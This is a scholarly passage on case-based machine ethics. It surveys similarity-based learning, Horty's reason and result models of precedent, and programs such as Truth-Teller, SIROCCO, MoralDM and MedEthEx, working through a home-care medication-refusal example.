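In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) gave learning programs a set of 50 actions with moral scores from −3 to 3. In each round, a program chose one of ten randomly selected actions and received a reward based on that action's score. It used a table of how similar the actions were to guess the value of those it hadn't tried. The researchers corrupted this table by varying amounts in more than 2,300 runs.

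The closer the table was to the correct one, the fewer immoral actions the programs took, with correlations from −0.70 to −0.80 across three kinds of program. When the table was inaccurate enough, the programs did worse than a standard method that ignored similarity. This first experiment was easy for the programs, though, because the researchers calculated similarity directly from the moral scores, so an accurate table showed which actions were equally good. They then collected moral and similarity ratings of 50 written actions from people, and again found that language models with more human-like similarity judgements learned faster and took fewer immoral actions.

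The harm from a bad table is the more important result for a case-based assistant, because an assistant with the right settled cases but a poor measure of similarity may make worse decisions than one with no measure of similarity.

In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) looked for moral prototypes inside 23 language models. They used 251,334 human judgements of everyday actions, sorted into ten categories such as care, harm, loyalty and betrayal. For each category, they averaged a model's internal activations for the most typical actions to get a prototype. They then checked whether people judged actions closer to the prototype to be more typical.

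The correlation was positive but modest, averaging 0.37 even at the best layer of each model and never exceeding 0.55 for any model and category. The prototypes for care and harm, though opposite categories, pointed in broadly similar directions in 18 of the 23 models. Those for sanctity and degradation pointed in opposite directions in every model.

These figures may make the models look worse than they are. Li and colleagues calculated typicality from how good or bad someone thought an action was and how far they expected others to agree, which isn't quite the same as how typical the action is. Each judgement also came from a single person, so some of the mismatch could be noise. Two prototypes can also point in similar directions and still have a usable boundary between them. But a designer who drew Voronoi cells directly in a model's activations would still have little reason to assume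 that the boundaries matched the ones people would draw.

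## Precedent: how past decisions limit new ones

Similarity measures, prototypes and conceptual spaces all use settled cases to pick a verdict on a new one. Common-law courts also use settled cases to rule verdicts out, because a later court may not simply contradict an earlier one. Horty (2025) formalizes this practice in *The Logic of Precedent*. He thinks people reason this way well outside the law, and he introduces the idea with the example of a family.

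### Following and distinguishing a household ruling

Jack and Jo have agreed to treat each other's decisions about their children as precedents. One night Emma asks to stay up and watch television. She has done her chores and homework but hasn't finished her dinner, and Jo says yes because Emma is now nine. The next day Max, who is twelve, asks Jack for the same thing. Max has done his chores but hasn't finished his dinner or homework, and Jack refuses because of the homework. Max complains that Jo has already made a rule that children of nine or over can stay up.

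If such rules have no exceptions, Max is right. But most legal theorists think a later court may distinguish an earlier case, and Jack can do that by pointing out that Emma had finished her homework. The household rule then becomes "children of nine or over can stay up, unless they have failed to do their homework".

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, building on work by A. W. B. Simpson, argued that a rule can constrain someone like Jack, even though he can rewrite it, because a later court can rewrite a rule only within two limits. First, it may only narrow the rule by adding a restriction. Second, the narrower rule must still give the old verdict in the original case and in any later case that relied on it. "Girls can stay up" would stop Max from watching television, but it breaks the first limit because it lets a seven-year-old girl stay up, and Jo's rule didn't cover her. "Children of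 nine or over who have finished their dinner can stay up" breaks the second because Emma was allowed to stay up without finishing hers. Paulo's version of casuistry has the same two limits.

These limits look rather arbitrary, because Jack may narrow the rule but not rewrite it some other way, even if that would improve it. Horty answers that Jack is constrained by Jo's judgement about which reasons matter more, not by her rule.

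### The reason model, step by step

Horty developed his account, the reason model, from a proposal by the legal philosopher Grant Lamond. It describes a situation by its factors, each a fact that always favours the same side. A reason is a set of factors that all favour one side, and adding another such factor never weakens it. A case consists of the facts, which are all the factors present; a rule, which names the reason the decision maker relied on; and the outcome.

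Each decision creates a priority ordering among reasons. Suppose that case *c* has facts *X* and that the winning side won because of reason *R*. For any reason *U* on the losing side and any reason *V* on the winning side, the case ranks *U* below *V* under this condition:

$$U <_c V \quad\text{if and only if}\quad U \subseteq X \ \text{ and } \ R \subseteq V$$

The winning reason in a past case outranks all the opposing reasons in that case, and so does any stronger version of that reason.

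In Emma's case, Jo ranked being nine above leaving dinner unfinished. If Jack refused Max because of the dinner, he would reverse that ranking. But Emma's case involved no unfinished homework, so Jo never ranked it, and Jack can rank it above age without contradicting her.

A case base is inconsistent if it ranks one reason below another and also above it. A court that starts with a consistent case base may make any decision that keeps it consistent. A verdict is required if every decision for the opposite verdict would make the case base inconsistent. Horty shows that this ban on inconsistency is equivalent to the two limits on narrowing a rule, which gives those limits the justification they seemed to lack.

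*Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases* (Canavotto, 2022) illustrates the ordering with a case that has two factors for the plaintiff and one for the defendant. The paper's tax examples can supply the facts. A person has moved abroad and wants to pay income tax there, but the home country objects. Two factors favour the home country: the person spent only one month abroad and owns a house at home. One factor favours the person, who has a permanent job abroad. The court finds for the home country because of the short stay.

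This decision ranks the short stay above the job. It also ranks the short stay and the house together above the job, since the two together are a stronger reason for the same side. But it doesn't rank the house alone against the job, because the court didn't rely on the house. If the next person has a house at home and a job abroad but has stayed away longer, the court can decide either way.

### Where factors came from: HYPO and CATO

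Factors come from programs for legal argument. In the 1980s Rissland and Ashley built HYPO, which generated arguments about the misuse of trade secrets under US law. Aleven and Ashley later built a successor, CATO, which used simpler yes-or-no factors. Bench-Capon's *HYPO'S Legacy* introduces a collection of papers that build on HYPO, including work on precedential constraint.

HYPO and CATO produced the arguments that good lawyers might make, as Prakken (2021) explains in *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint*. They didn't work out who should win. Suppose a company bribed a rival's employee to get a secret. The rival had taken security measures, but it had disclosed the secret to outsiders, and anyone could have reverse-engineered the product. The rival's lawyer cites a case that another plaintiff won after taking security measures. The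 company's lawyer distinguishes that case because the defendant had deceived the plaintiff and nobody could have reverse-engineered the product. The company's lawyer then cites a case that a defendant won despite a bribe, and the rival's lawyer distinguishes that one too. HYPO and CATO could produce an exchange like this, but they didn't address when past decisions leave a court no choice, which is the question Horty took up.

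### The result model

The result model is a more modest account that ignores the reasons courts give. A precedent requires the same verdict only in a new case that is at least as strong for the winning side. The new case must contain every factor that favoured the winner in the old one and add none that favours the loser. Horty now prefers to call this the a fortiori model, and he treats it as the special case of the reason model in which every court relies on all the factors that favour the winner.

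The tax precedent shows how much difference the court's reason makes:

| Facts of the new case | Reason model | Result model |
|---|---|---|
| Short stay, house at home, job abroad | home country must win | home country must win |
| Short stay, job abroad | home country must win | open |
| House at home, job abroad | open | open |
| Short stay, job abroad, bank account abroad | open, but the person can't win because of the job alone | open |

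In the second row, the court has already said that a short stay is enough to outweigh a job. The result model does not use that statement, only the fact that the earlier person also had a house.

The reason model therefore draws more constraints on later decisions from each case, but someone has to supply the reasons. That would have been awkward for the US research commission, whose members agreed on verdicts but not on the reasons for them. They could easily have contributed cases to the result model. To use the reason model, they would have had to agree on a reason for each verdict or cite every factor on the winning side, in which case the two models would give the same answers.

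### Case X is open

Harm and understanding come in degrees, so they are dimensions, not factors. Prakken sets out Horty's version of the result model for dimensions, in which the designer only has to say which direction on each dimension favours which side. In the medication example, more harm favours notifying and more understanding favours respecting the refusal. A new case must get the same verdict as a settled case if it supports that verdict at least as strongly on every dimension.

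| Settled case | Verdict | Requires the same verdict if | Does X (6, 7) qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (8, 2) | notify | harm is at least 8 and understanding at most 2 | no, on both counts |
| B (2, 8) | respect | harm is at most 2 and understanding at least 8 | no, on both counts |
| C (4, 9) | respect | harm is at most 4 and understanding at least 9 | no, on both counts |
| D (9, 6) | notify | harm is at least 9 and understanding at most 6 | no, on both counts |

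No settled case requires either verdict, so the assistant may notify the clinician or respect the refusal. The nearest-case method did decide X, but its verdict depended on the weight and scale the designer chose for the understanding score. Neither choice affects the result model, which has no weights and depends only on which of two scores is higher.

The two baseline methods, the threshold rule and the utility score, help to explain why X is open. Both fit A to D, both treat more harm as a reason to notify, and neither treats more understanding as one. Any method that shares these features must also give every verdict that the result model requires. Such methods can disagree only about open cases, and these two disagree about X. The result model therefore identifies the cases in which the verdict depends on the designer's choice of threshold or weight.

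The disadvantage is that the assistant has no answer while the patient in X waits. With only four settled cases, this will happen often. The assistant could ask a reviewer, whose answer would then become a precedent. If the reviewer says "respect", every later refusal with a harm of 6 or less and an understanding of 7 or more must get the same verdict.

One unusual case can decide far too many later ones. In case E, the dying patient scored 10 for harm and 8 for understanding, and the verdict was "respect". Because 10 is the highest possible harm score, E requires the assistant to respect every refusal by a patient who scores 8 or more for understanding, however great the harm. The reviewers surely didn't intend this. They respected her refusal because she was dying, but the record doesn't include that fact. If the designer adds "the patient is dying" as a factor in favour of respecting a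 refusal, E no longer applies to patients who aren't dying. In the exemplar model, adding E made little difference to X. A missing factor can do much more damage when past cases are binding, and so could a planted precedent.

### Reasons that come in degrees

A court's stated reason can settle cases that the figures alone leave open. Prakken gives the example of a taxpayer who spent 30 months abroad and earned 60% of their income there. The court accepts that their tax residence has changed, and adds that 12 months would have been enough at that percentage. The next taxpayer has spent 24 months abroad and earned 75% there. Under the result model, the court can decide either way, because 24 months is less than 30. Under Prakken's reason model, the precedent requires the court to accept the change, because the new taxpayer exceeds both 12 months and 60%.

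Other ways of combining reasons with dimensions have had problems. Horty's 2019 version required exactly the same verdicts as the result model, so the stated reasons had no effect. He fixed this in 2020, but Prakken doubts that the revised model is easy to apply, because people often can't say which side a particular value favours. For example, it is hard to say whether an understanding of 7 is a reason to respect a refusal or a reason to call someone. It is much easier to say that 8 favours respecting it more than 7 does, and Prakken's model requires only comparisons of this kind.

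Suppose the reviewers of case C had added a rule that the assistant should respect a refusal whenever harm is at most 6 and understanding at least 7. That would settle X in the patient's favour. But the reviewers of D could just as well have added a rule to notify whenever harm is at least 6 and understanding at most 7. Each rule fits its own case, but together they require opposite verdicts in X. Prakken therefore adds that a court may not choose a rule that makes a consistent case base require opposite verdicts on the same facts. This prevents the contradiction, but whichever reviewers state their rule first then determine the verdict in X.

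### When settled cases already conflict

The ban on inconsistency works only if the settled cases are already consistent, which Canavotto calls unrealistic. Applied literally to a case base that contains a conflict, the ban would forbid every decision, because adding a case can't remove the conflict. Canavotto develops a repair suggested by Horty, under which a court may not add new inconsistencies but doesn't have to resolve old ones.

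In her tax examples, Mr A spent only a month abroad but had a permanent job there, and his home country won because of the short stay. Mrs B had the same short stay and a permanent job, but had also opened a bank account abroad, and she won because of the job. The two decisions rank the short stay and the job in opposite orders.

In a new case, Mr C has a short stay, a job abroad and a house at home. Only the job is in his favour, and in Mr A's case a job didn't outweigh a short stay. In Mrs B's case it did, but she had no house at home, so her case doesn't show that a job can outweigh both a short stay and a house. Mr C must therefore lose, even though the precedents contradict each other.

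Canavotto turns this into a general test. A past case is a defeater of a proposed decision if it went the other way, the reason for its outcome is also present in the new case, and the reason now proposed was present in the old one. A past case is a supporter if it went the same way, the factors in its reason are all part of the reason now proposed, and it contained every opposing factor in the new case. The court may not make a decision that has a defeater and no supporter. Mr A's case is a defeater of any decision in favour of Mr C, and Mrs B's case is not a supporter of one.

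Canavotto proves that a court always has at least one permissible decision and never has to reach both verdicts. This is useful for a machine that has to act, because in many logics of obligation contradictory norms produce contradictory duties. The verdicts can still be wrong, and if the court was wrong about Mr A, Mr C loses because of its mistake.

The test is also practical to run. Applying the definition directly would mean comparing every possible reason on one side with every possible reason on the other. With *m* factors on one side and *n* on the other, there are $2^{m+n}$ pairs, which is more than a trillion when each side has 20 factors. Canavotto's test instead compares the proposed decision with the settled cases. If *p* of them went the other way and *q* went the same way, it needs at most $p + 2q$ comparisons, or 1,500 for a thousand cases split evenly.

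If precedents conflict and both verdicts are permissible, Canavotto suggests preferring a decision that has fewer defeaters and at least as many supporters. This is a reasonable tie-breaker, but it makes the verdict depend partly on how often similar disputes happen to have come up, as in the exemplar model.

### A robot childminder

Canavotto, Horty and Eric Pacuit want to use the reason model in machine ethics. *Normative Reasoning for AI*, a seminar report by Ciabattoni, Horty and colleagues (2023), includes a summary of their proposal, a hybrid approach in which people build up a body of norms in a way that is "piecemeal, distributed, and responsive to particular circumstances". The summary mentions a robot childminder as a possible application.

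Thoelke (2024), in *Towards a generalized Reason model*, explains the appeal of combining norms that programmers write by hand in a logical language with norms that a machine learns from data. Each method alone lacks something designers want, such as transparency or the ability to handle many norms. With precedents, nobody has to write every norm in advance, and each addition comes with a reason that people can read.

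In Jack and Jo's household, such a childminder might work as follows. The robot stores Jo's decision about Emma together with the reason. If Emma leaves her dinner again and nothing else has changed, the robot lets her stay up without asking anyone. When Max asks to stay up but hasn't done his homework, the robot finds that either answer is permissible, so it calls a parent. Jack says no because of the homework, and the robot stores that too. The parents rank age, dinner, chores and homework a few at a time as the children ask, so they never have to rank them all at once.

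Horty argues that precedent merges the values of many individuals into one shared ordering of reasons, which can support decisions that affect a whole community. He calls this a sensible way of combining people's values, though perhaps not the only or the best one. He is right to be cautious, because the ordering depends on who decides first. If Emma had asked Jack, and he had refused because of her dinner, Jo would have had to accept that dinner outranks age. Both parents must respect the shared ordering, even though it may not be what either of them would have chosen.

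The childminder would also need concepts broader than its basic factors. In *The Importance of Intermediate Factors*, Canavotto and Horty (2023) imagine that Emma asks Jo for ice cream. Emma has folded her clothes and handed in her homework, but she has also thrown her toys on the floor and been inattentive in class. Jo says yes, reasoning that Emma tidied her room and so behaved at home, and that this outweighs her misbehaving at school. Later Max, who has made his bed but interrupted his teacher, asks Jack for ice cream. Because Max has also behaved at home and misbehaved at school, Jo's decision requires Jack to say yes.

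If the robot stores only the basic facts, Jo's decision ranks folding clothes above throwing toys and being inattentive. It doesn't cover making beds or interrupting teachers, so Jack is free to refuse. Leaving out the intermediate steps can also create a requirement that wasn't there before. Bench-Capon objects that in law, programmers create these intermediate concepts, which have no legal standing. Canavotto and Horty concede that he may be right about the trade-secret programs, but they are interested in moral reasoning more widely. Their answer is fairly convincing for a family, since "behaved at home" is something a parent would say. For a home-care assistant, someone would still have to decide which concepts link a patient's words to a score for understanding.

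The reason model also can't add reasons up. One case may rank a short stay above a job abroad, and another may rank it above a foreign bank account, but these rankings don't determine whether the short stay outweighs the job and the account together. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024), in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, criticize Horty's earlier work on reasons on similar grounds. Their alternative gives each reason a numerical weight, which a program estimates from settled cases by repeatedly varying the weights and keeping those that fit best. On artificial cases involving 50 considerations, the program chose the right verdict roughly 90% of the time. But giving every consideration the same weight produced the right verdict in 62% to 73% of cases, depending on the formula. Much of the success therefore came from knowing which reasons were for and against each action,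 which people would have to specify for real cases.

Other researchers have begun to draw on this work. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (2026) proposes an AI architecture that decides what an agent may do by weighing reasons. It cites a 2022 paper by Canavotto and Horty for the point that feedback from cases can inform such reasons.

### Does the reason model collapse?

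Judges sometimes avoid following a precedent by reinterpreting the reason for it. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, gives the example of an airline that refuses to carry a passenger's dog. The court rules for the passenger because the dog is an assistance animal, even though it poses a hygiene risk. The dog was also on a leash, but the court didn't rely on that. In the next dispute, an assistance dog poses the same risk but has no leash. Under the reason model, the passenger must win. But the new court may reinterpret the earlier decision as depending on both the dog's role and the leash, and then rule for the airline.

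Mullins calls this restrictive reinterpretation and says that courts undeniably do it. The House of Lords, for example, once avoided precedents that protected employers from liability when one employee injured another. It confined those precedents to employees engaged in the same activity.

If courts can freely rewrite the reasons for past decisions, they can expand every reason in the case base until it lists all the factors on the winning side. Mullins proves that the reason model then requires exactly the same verdicts as the result model. The reasons courts originally gave would no longer constrain anyone.

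Horty replies that this is a disguised form of overruling, not distinguishing. When Jack distinguishes Emma's case, he adds a ranking to the ordering and leaves Jo's in place. The second court instead removes a ranking when it reinterprets the airline case. "Assistance dog on a leash" still outranks the hygiene risk, but "assistance dog" alone no longer does.

Mullins agrees that reinterpretation is a kind of overruling but doesn't think calling it that solves the problem. A court that reinterprets a case must keep its facts and outcome, unlike a court that throws the case out. Mullins suggests that only courts with the power to overrule should be able to reinterpret. Repeated reliance on a reason can also make it harder to revise. Suppose another court had relied on the dog's role alone in a case where the dog had its own ticket but no leash. A judge who now wanted to add the leash to the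 rule could reinterpret the first case but not the second, and would look opportunistic. Mullins regards this limit as a matter of coherence more than a strict prohibition.

Another solution is to count the missing leash as a factor for the airline, so that the second court can distinguish the case in the ordinary way. This works for leashes, but Mullins points out that it doesn't work for every factor. In a trade-secret dispute, the fact that nobody bribed an employee doesn't help the defendant. And if a record doesn't mention a leash, there may have been no leash, or nobody may have written it down. Prakken shows that counting absences as factors never changes what the result model requires but can change what the reason model requires. The designer of a home-care assistant would have to decide for each factor what its absence from the record means.

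The collapse seems less serious for machines than for courts, because a designer can control who edits the stored reasons. The reasons will continue to constrain new decisions if only named reviewers can change them and the system logs every change. But if the assistant can restate an old reason whenever it conflicts with a new decision, only the facts and verdicts of past cases will bind it.

### Should moral precedents bind at all?

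A court's decision binds later courts because the court has authority. Critics of the analogy between casuistry and common law have pointed out that most moral verdicts have no such authority. A 2026 proposal, *Defeasible Case-Based Reasoning in Ethics*, therefore gives moral precedents a weaker role. They support presumptive arguments, which further considerations can defeat. A formal calculus generates these arguments from the precedents. The proposal then uses a method that goes back to the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung to determine which arguments a rational person should accept, based on which arguments attack which others.

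In case X, C could support an argument for respecting the refusal, and D could support one for notifying the clinician. These arguments attack each other, so a cautious version of Dung's method accepts neither. Suppose the assistant learns that the harm in X would be easy to reverse, while the harm in D was permanent. That gives it an argument against relying on D. If nothing defeats this new argument, the argument from C survives and the assistant respects the refusal.

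This is closer to how casuists used their cases, and it makes a bad precedent easier to resist, but it gives up some of the predictability that makes precedent useful. If Jack can set aside Jo's decision whenever he finds a good enough argument, neither Max nor a robot can reliably tell what the decision about Emma means for Max.

A designer could combine the two approaches by having the assistant follow the settled cases strictly wherever the result model requires a verdict, and treat them as arguments in open cases like X. But a mistaken verdict would still bind the assistant in every case at least as strong, so someone would need the power to overrule it.

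## Computer programs that compared moral cases

HYPO and CATO compared legal disputes. From the 1990s onwards, researchers wrote similar programs for moral dilemmas, and a few tested theirs against the judgement of ethicists or the public. All but two of the programs described here predate large language models.

### Truth-Teller: comparing two dilemmas

Kevin Ashley, who had helped build both legal programs, wrote Truth-Teller with Bruce McLaren in the mid-1990s. The user gives the program two dilemmas about whether to tell someone the truth. Each dilemma must already be broken down into the people involved, their relationships, the possible actions, and the reasons for and against each action.

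Truth-Teller first matches the reasons in one case with those in the other. It then looks for relationships that make a reason stronger or weaker, such as a duty to be more open with family than with strangers. Finally, it selects the most important similarities and differences and describes them in English.

Suppose a doctor is deciding whether to tell a patient about a serious diagnosis, and a shop assistant is deciding whether to tell a customer that a coat doesn't suit him. In both cases honesty is a reason to speak, and sparing someone's feelings is a reason not to. But honesty matters more in the doctor's case because the patient trusts the doctor with his health. The patient also needs the information to choose a treatment, which is a reason to speak that doesn't apply in the shop. Truth-Teller outputs points like these, and the user makes the decision.

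Five professional ethicists graded twenty of the program's comparisons from 1 to 10. The averages were 6.3 for reasonableness, 6.2 for completeness and 6.1 for sensitivity to context. Two comparisons written by people and graded alongside them averaged 8.2, 7.7 and 7.8. Two are too few to estimate the gap reliably, but the program's grades were respectable for the time.

### SIROCCO: finding precedents for engineers

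McLaren's next program, SIROCCO, used real cases decided by the Board of Ethical Review of the US National Society of Professional Engineers. The board publishes opinions on engineers' conduct, citing the society's code of ethics and its own earlier opinions. In one case, tenants sued the owner of their apartment building over its defects, and the owner's lawyer hired an engineer to inspect it. The engineer found structural faults that put the tenants in immediate danger. The lawyer told him to keep this confidential, and he did.

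The code requires engineers to protect the public and to respect confidences, but these provisions are too general to settle the case alone. McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, argued that experts give such principles a more definite meaning over time by linking them to the facts of particular cases. On this view, the meaning of "protect the public" is roughly how the board has applied the phrase in its decisions.

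A user describes a new case to SIROCCO as a sequence of events, written in a limited vocabulary. The program does a rough search for similar opinions, then compares the best candidates with the new case more closely, including the order of events. It then uses the links the board made between facts and principles to suggest which code provisions and past opinions may be relevant.

McLaren tested whether those links helped by comparing SIROCCO with a version that lacked them. The full version was better at predicting the relevant principles and cases. It also did better than a program that searched the full text of the opinions, but worse than the ethics board itself.

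These tests measure whether a program finds the material experts would use, a more modest aim than reaching the right verdict. McLaren chose this aim because he thought ethical problems were too poorly defined for a program to decide. For case X, a program like SIROCCO could retrieve C and D, along with a principle about consent and another about preventing harm. That would help a clinician, but a home-care assistant alone with the patient would still need a way to decide what to do.

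### MoralDM: judging by analogy

MoralDM, which Morteza Dehghani, Kenneth Forbus and colleagues presented in 2008, chooses an action. Its input is a short dilemma in simplified English, which a language-processing program translates into logical statements about who does what and what causes what.

In one of the dilemmas, a convoy is carrying food to a refugee camp during a famine. Sending it to a second camp would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Most people in the original psychology experiment refused to redirect the convoy, and MoralDM has rules intended to reproduce this. When a choice involves a protected value, such as human life, the rules make the program less sensitive to numbers and less likely to choose an action that causes harm.

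Alongside the rules, MoralDM uses structure mapping to compare a new dilemma with ones it has already solved. If it finds a good match, it makes the same decision. In its first test, it agreed with the majority of human participants on all eight dilemmas. Choosing at random between two options would produce that result about once in 256 attempts, so the agreement was probably not luck. But the researchers had written the rules with this kind of dilemma in mind.

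The original MoralDM compared each new dilemma with every stored one, which becomes impractical when the case base is large. Joseph Blass and Forbus addressed this in 2015 with a two-stage search. A quick comparison of surface content picks out a few candidates, and structure mapping then compares only those with the new dilemma. They also let the program merge similar cases into a generalisation, which keeps what the cases share and records how often each remaining fact occurs. For example, the program might merge two cases of killing one person to save five, only one of which involves a trolley. In the resulting generalisation, the killing is certain and the trolley has a probability of one half.

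Blass and Forbus tested this on dilemmas that were easy to confuse with each other, and retrieving generalisations worked better than retrieving individual cases. MoralDM's generalisations preserve the causal relations that its cases share, unlike the average of two scores that misclassified the dying patient in case E. Merging also makes incidental details less prominent, which helps when those details would lead the search to the wrong case. A rare but important exception could still disappear if the program merged it with cases that it only superficially resembled.

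### Guarini's networks and the revision of verdicts

In 2006 the philosopher Marcello Guarini explored how well a machine could judge moral cases without stated principles. He trained a simple recurrent network, a small neural network that reads a description piece by piece and retains some information about the earlier pieces. Each description covered one person killing another or allowing them to die, with a motive and a consequence. The network learned to classify the act as acceptable or unacceptable.

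After training, the network gave plausible answers to many cases it hadn't seen. This gives some support to particularists such as Dancy, because nobody had given the network a moral rule. But it had probably learned some general patterns, since it could hardly have classified new cases without them.

Guarini was more doubtful about reclassification, which means changing a verdict after reflection. Suppose the network has learned that a doctor may let a suffering patient die at the patient's request but may not kill the patient on request. Someone objects that the two cases differ only in how the death comes about, and that this difference shouldn't matter. To judge the objection, a person has to identify the difference and ask whether it matters in other cases. If it doesn't, many other verdicts may have to change. Guarini concluded that this kind of revision needs principles, and that a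 designer who leaves out such revision assumes the original training cases were perfect.

His conclusion about revision rests more on argument than on the network's results, but it is persuasive. Retraining the network on a corrected verdict would change some of its other answers, but nobody could predict which ones or give a reason for the changes. A reviewer can use a principle such as "the way a death comes about matters less than the patient's consent" to identify which other cases to look at again, even if the principle is tentative and has exceptions.

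### MedEthEx: learning a principle from verdicts

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, agreed with Guarini that cases alone were not enough. With Chris Armen, they built MedEthEx, which uses cases to find a principle and then uses the principle to judge new cases.

It covers a single dilemma, in which a competent adult has refused a recommended treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The relevant duties are to avoid harm, to do good and to respect autonomy. For each action, a person scores each duty from −2 (serious violation) to +2 (full satisfaction).

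Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, work through a related case, in which a patient refuses a medicine that would make her slightly more comfortable. The scores for harm, good and autonomy, in that order, are (0, 1, −2) for notifying an overseer and (0, −1, 2) for not notifying. Subtracting the second from the first gives (0, 2, −4), so notifying does somewhat more good but is much worse for autonomy.

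MedEthEx learns from differences like these by inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that fit a set of examples. It starts with the hypothesis that every action is preferable to every other, which is too broad. With each example of a preferable action, it also receives the same pair in reverse as an example of what not to prefer. It then adds and tightens conditions, such as a minimum difference on a duty, until its hypothesis accepts all the correct preferences and none of the reversed ones.

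The dilemma has only 18 possible cases under this scoring. The Andersons and Armen used four for training, with verdicts based on a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. The program arrived at the principle that a health worker should challenge a refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would involve any harm or a severe loss of benefit. The principle gave the right answer in the other 14 cases, judged by what the Andersons took to be the consensus of ethicists.

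The Andersons say that, as far as they know, nobody had stated this principle before. The result is neat, but the 14 correct answers are less impressive because they all concern the same dilemma and the same three duties, and rely on a consensus that the researchers assumed.

Once it has the principle, the program no longer needs the cases. It checks whether a new patient's scores meet the principle's conditions, not whether the patient is more like C or like D. In this respect MedEthEx resembles Brewer's judge, who uses precedents to find a rule and then applies the rule. The Andersons wanted the program to work this way because a machine can cite a principle to justify its decision.

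They used the same principle in EthEl, an elder-care system that makes almost the same choice as the home-care assistant. EthEl reminds patients to take their medication and decides when a refusal is serious enough to notify an overseer. A doctor enters the greatest harm that missing a dose could cause, the greatest benefit of taking it, and how many hours it would take for the harm to occur and for the benefit to be lost. As time passes, EthEl raises the scores for notifying, and it contacts the overseer once the principle favours doing so.

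The principle also fits the medication example, if any expected harm counts as a violation of the duty to avoid harm. "Fully autonomous" then has to mean an understanding score at or above some threshold. Any threshold above 6 and no higher than 8 gives the settled verdicts in A to D. If the threshold is 7 or less, the patient in X is fully autonomous and the assistant respects her refusal. If it is 7.5, the assistant notifies. Learning a principle from the cases therefore doesn't settle X either, because somebody still has to decide how much understanding is enough.

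### GenEth and the criticism of duty scores

The Andersons' later program, GenEth, is meant to work for any dilemma on which ethicists agree. It doesn't start with a fixed list of duties. An ethicist enters a case, names its morally relevant features and says which action is right. If two cases have identical descriptions but opposite verdicts, the ethicist has to add a feature or a finer scale that distinguishes them. GenEth then revises its principle to fit the cases.

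To test the principles, the Andersons gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions from four areas, including medication reminders and assisted driving. Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123 (about 88%) agreed with the principles. One of the five was the project's own ethicist, so the result is not fully independent.

Hooker and Kim's main objection is that the method depends on ethicists' intuitions. They cite experiments in which morally irrelevant details of a situation changed people's intuitions, and say that professional ethicists do no better than anyone else. Their evidence about professional ethicists is indirect, as they acknowledge in a footnote, because the review they cite compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour. They add that the method can't help where ethicists disagree. The Andersons reply that machines shouldn't make decisions in those cases, but as Hooker and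 Kim say, declining to choose is also a choice, since an assistant that does nothing about a refusal has in practice respected it.

They also object to the scores for autonomy. In their example, a company could please 10,000 shareholders by giving false testimony that sends an innocent manager to prison. If each shareholder's benefit counts as 1, the violation of her autonomy must score −10,001 to rule out the testimony, but with one shareholder, −2 would be enough. The value of her autonomy shouldn't depend on how many people would gain from violating it.

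This objection would be decisive against a program that added the scores together, but MedEthEx checks the difference on each duty separately, so a principle could forbid a serious violation of autonomy whatever the benefit. The objection does expose a gap, because someone has to fit the interests of 10,000 shareholders onto a scale that stops at 2, and the program provides no method for doing so.

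The roboticist Ronald Arkin, best known for a 2008 architecture meant to keep armed robots within the laws of war, later used cases for a different purpose. With Jason Borenstein and Alan Wagner, he proposed an architecture for robots that assist people, in which stored cases help the robot choose which ethical framework to apply. The framework then guides the action, much as a principle does on Peterson's map.

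### What people had decided before the programs ran

People had made much of the moral judgement before each of these programs started. Truth-Teller needed someone to list the reasons on each side. Guarini's case descriptions already included the motive, and the Andersons' programs needed scores for each duty. MoralDM could process simplified English, but psychologists and programmers had first reduced each dilemma to a few relevant facts.

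A small change to case X shows how much this can matter. With a harm score of 6 and an understanding score of 7, the threshold rule leads to notification, while the utility score and the nearest-case method lead to respecting the refusal. If a nurse thinks the patient is confused about the risks and lowers the understanding score to 5, the utility score becomes 6 − 5 = 1, and the squared distance becomes 20 to C and 10 to D, so all three methods lead to notification.

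Programs based on utilities have the same problem. An earlier program by the Andersons and Armen calculated the total pleasure an action would produce. It multiplied the pleasure's intensity, duration and probability for each person affected and added up the results, but the user had to supply all three numbers. The 2011 chapter *Computational Models of Ethical Reasoning* argues that every major ethical theory is difficult to compute without simplifying assumptions and subjective interpretation. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* criticises the field for neglecting how a machine would get correct input.

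Researchers tried to reduce this dependence early on. McLaren and Ashley built a web tool to help people describe cases for SIROCCO more consistently. In 2005 Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki proposed that household robots search the web for common opinions about an action and its usual consequences. The robots would then imitate millions of people instead of a few ethicists. This would avoid coding cases by hand, but it would make popular opinion the standard, and users might reasonably expect a robot to behave better than average. Forbus's group later used a language-processing system to translate Illinois court cases about intentional injuries into logical statements, from which other programs could derive rules.

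Large language models have now removed most of the manual coding. *ProEthica* (Rauch and Weber, 2026) describes a successor to SIROCCO that uses a language model to extract nine kinds of information from an engineering case, including roles, obligations, actions and constraints. In an example about an engineer who used AI in design work without the expertise to check the results, the system extracted more than 130 items and compared the case with 23 similar precedents. *A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation* (Rauch, 2026) reports a test in which searching these structured descriptions found more of the precedents that boards had cited than searching by text embeddings did.

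People still check the extraction. In the worked example, the user edited five definitions, approved three new categories and corrected one causal chain. Rauch and Weber had also chosen the nine kinds of information in advance, and the verdicts in the case base still come from a human board.

Automatic extraction doesn't improve those verdicts either. In *Towards Unifying the Descriptive and Prescriptive for Machine Ethics*, Olson argues that a system that learns morality only from what people tell it has to "get lucky with ethical inputs". Olson thinks a machine should grasp some basic moral norms without relying on anyone's testimony, which would also give it some protection against people who deliberately train it badly. But somebody would have to choose those norms, so this too leaves an important moral judgement to the designer.

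It is also unclear how well language models notice relevant facts that nobody has pointed out. Most tests of their moral judgement use short scenarios whose writers have already selected the relevant facts. The patient in X might mention only once, in the middle of a long conversation about her grandchildren, that the tablets make her sick. A model could do very well on these tests and still leave that remark out of the case record.

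## Language models trained or guided by cases

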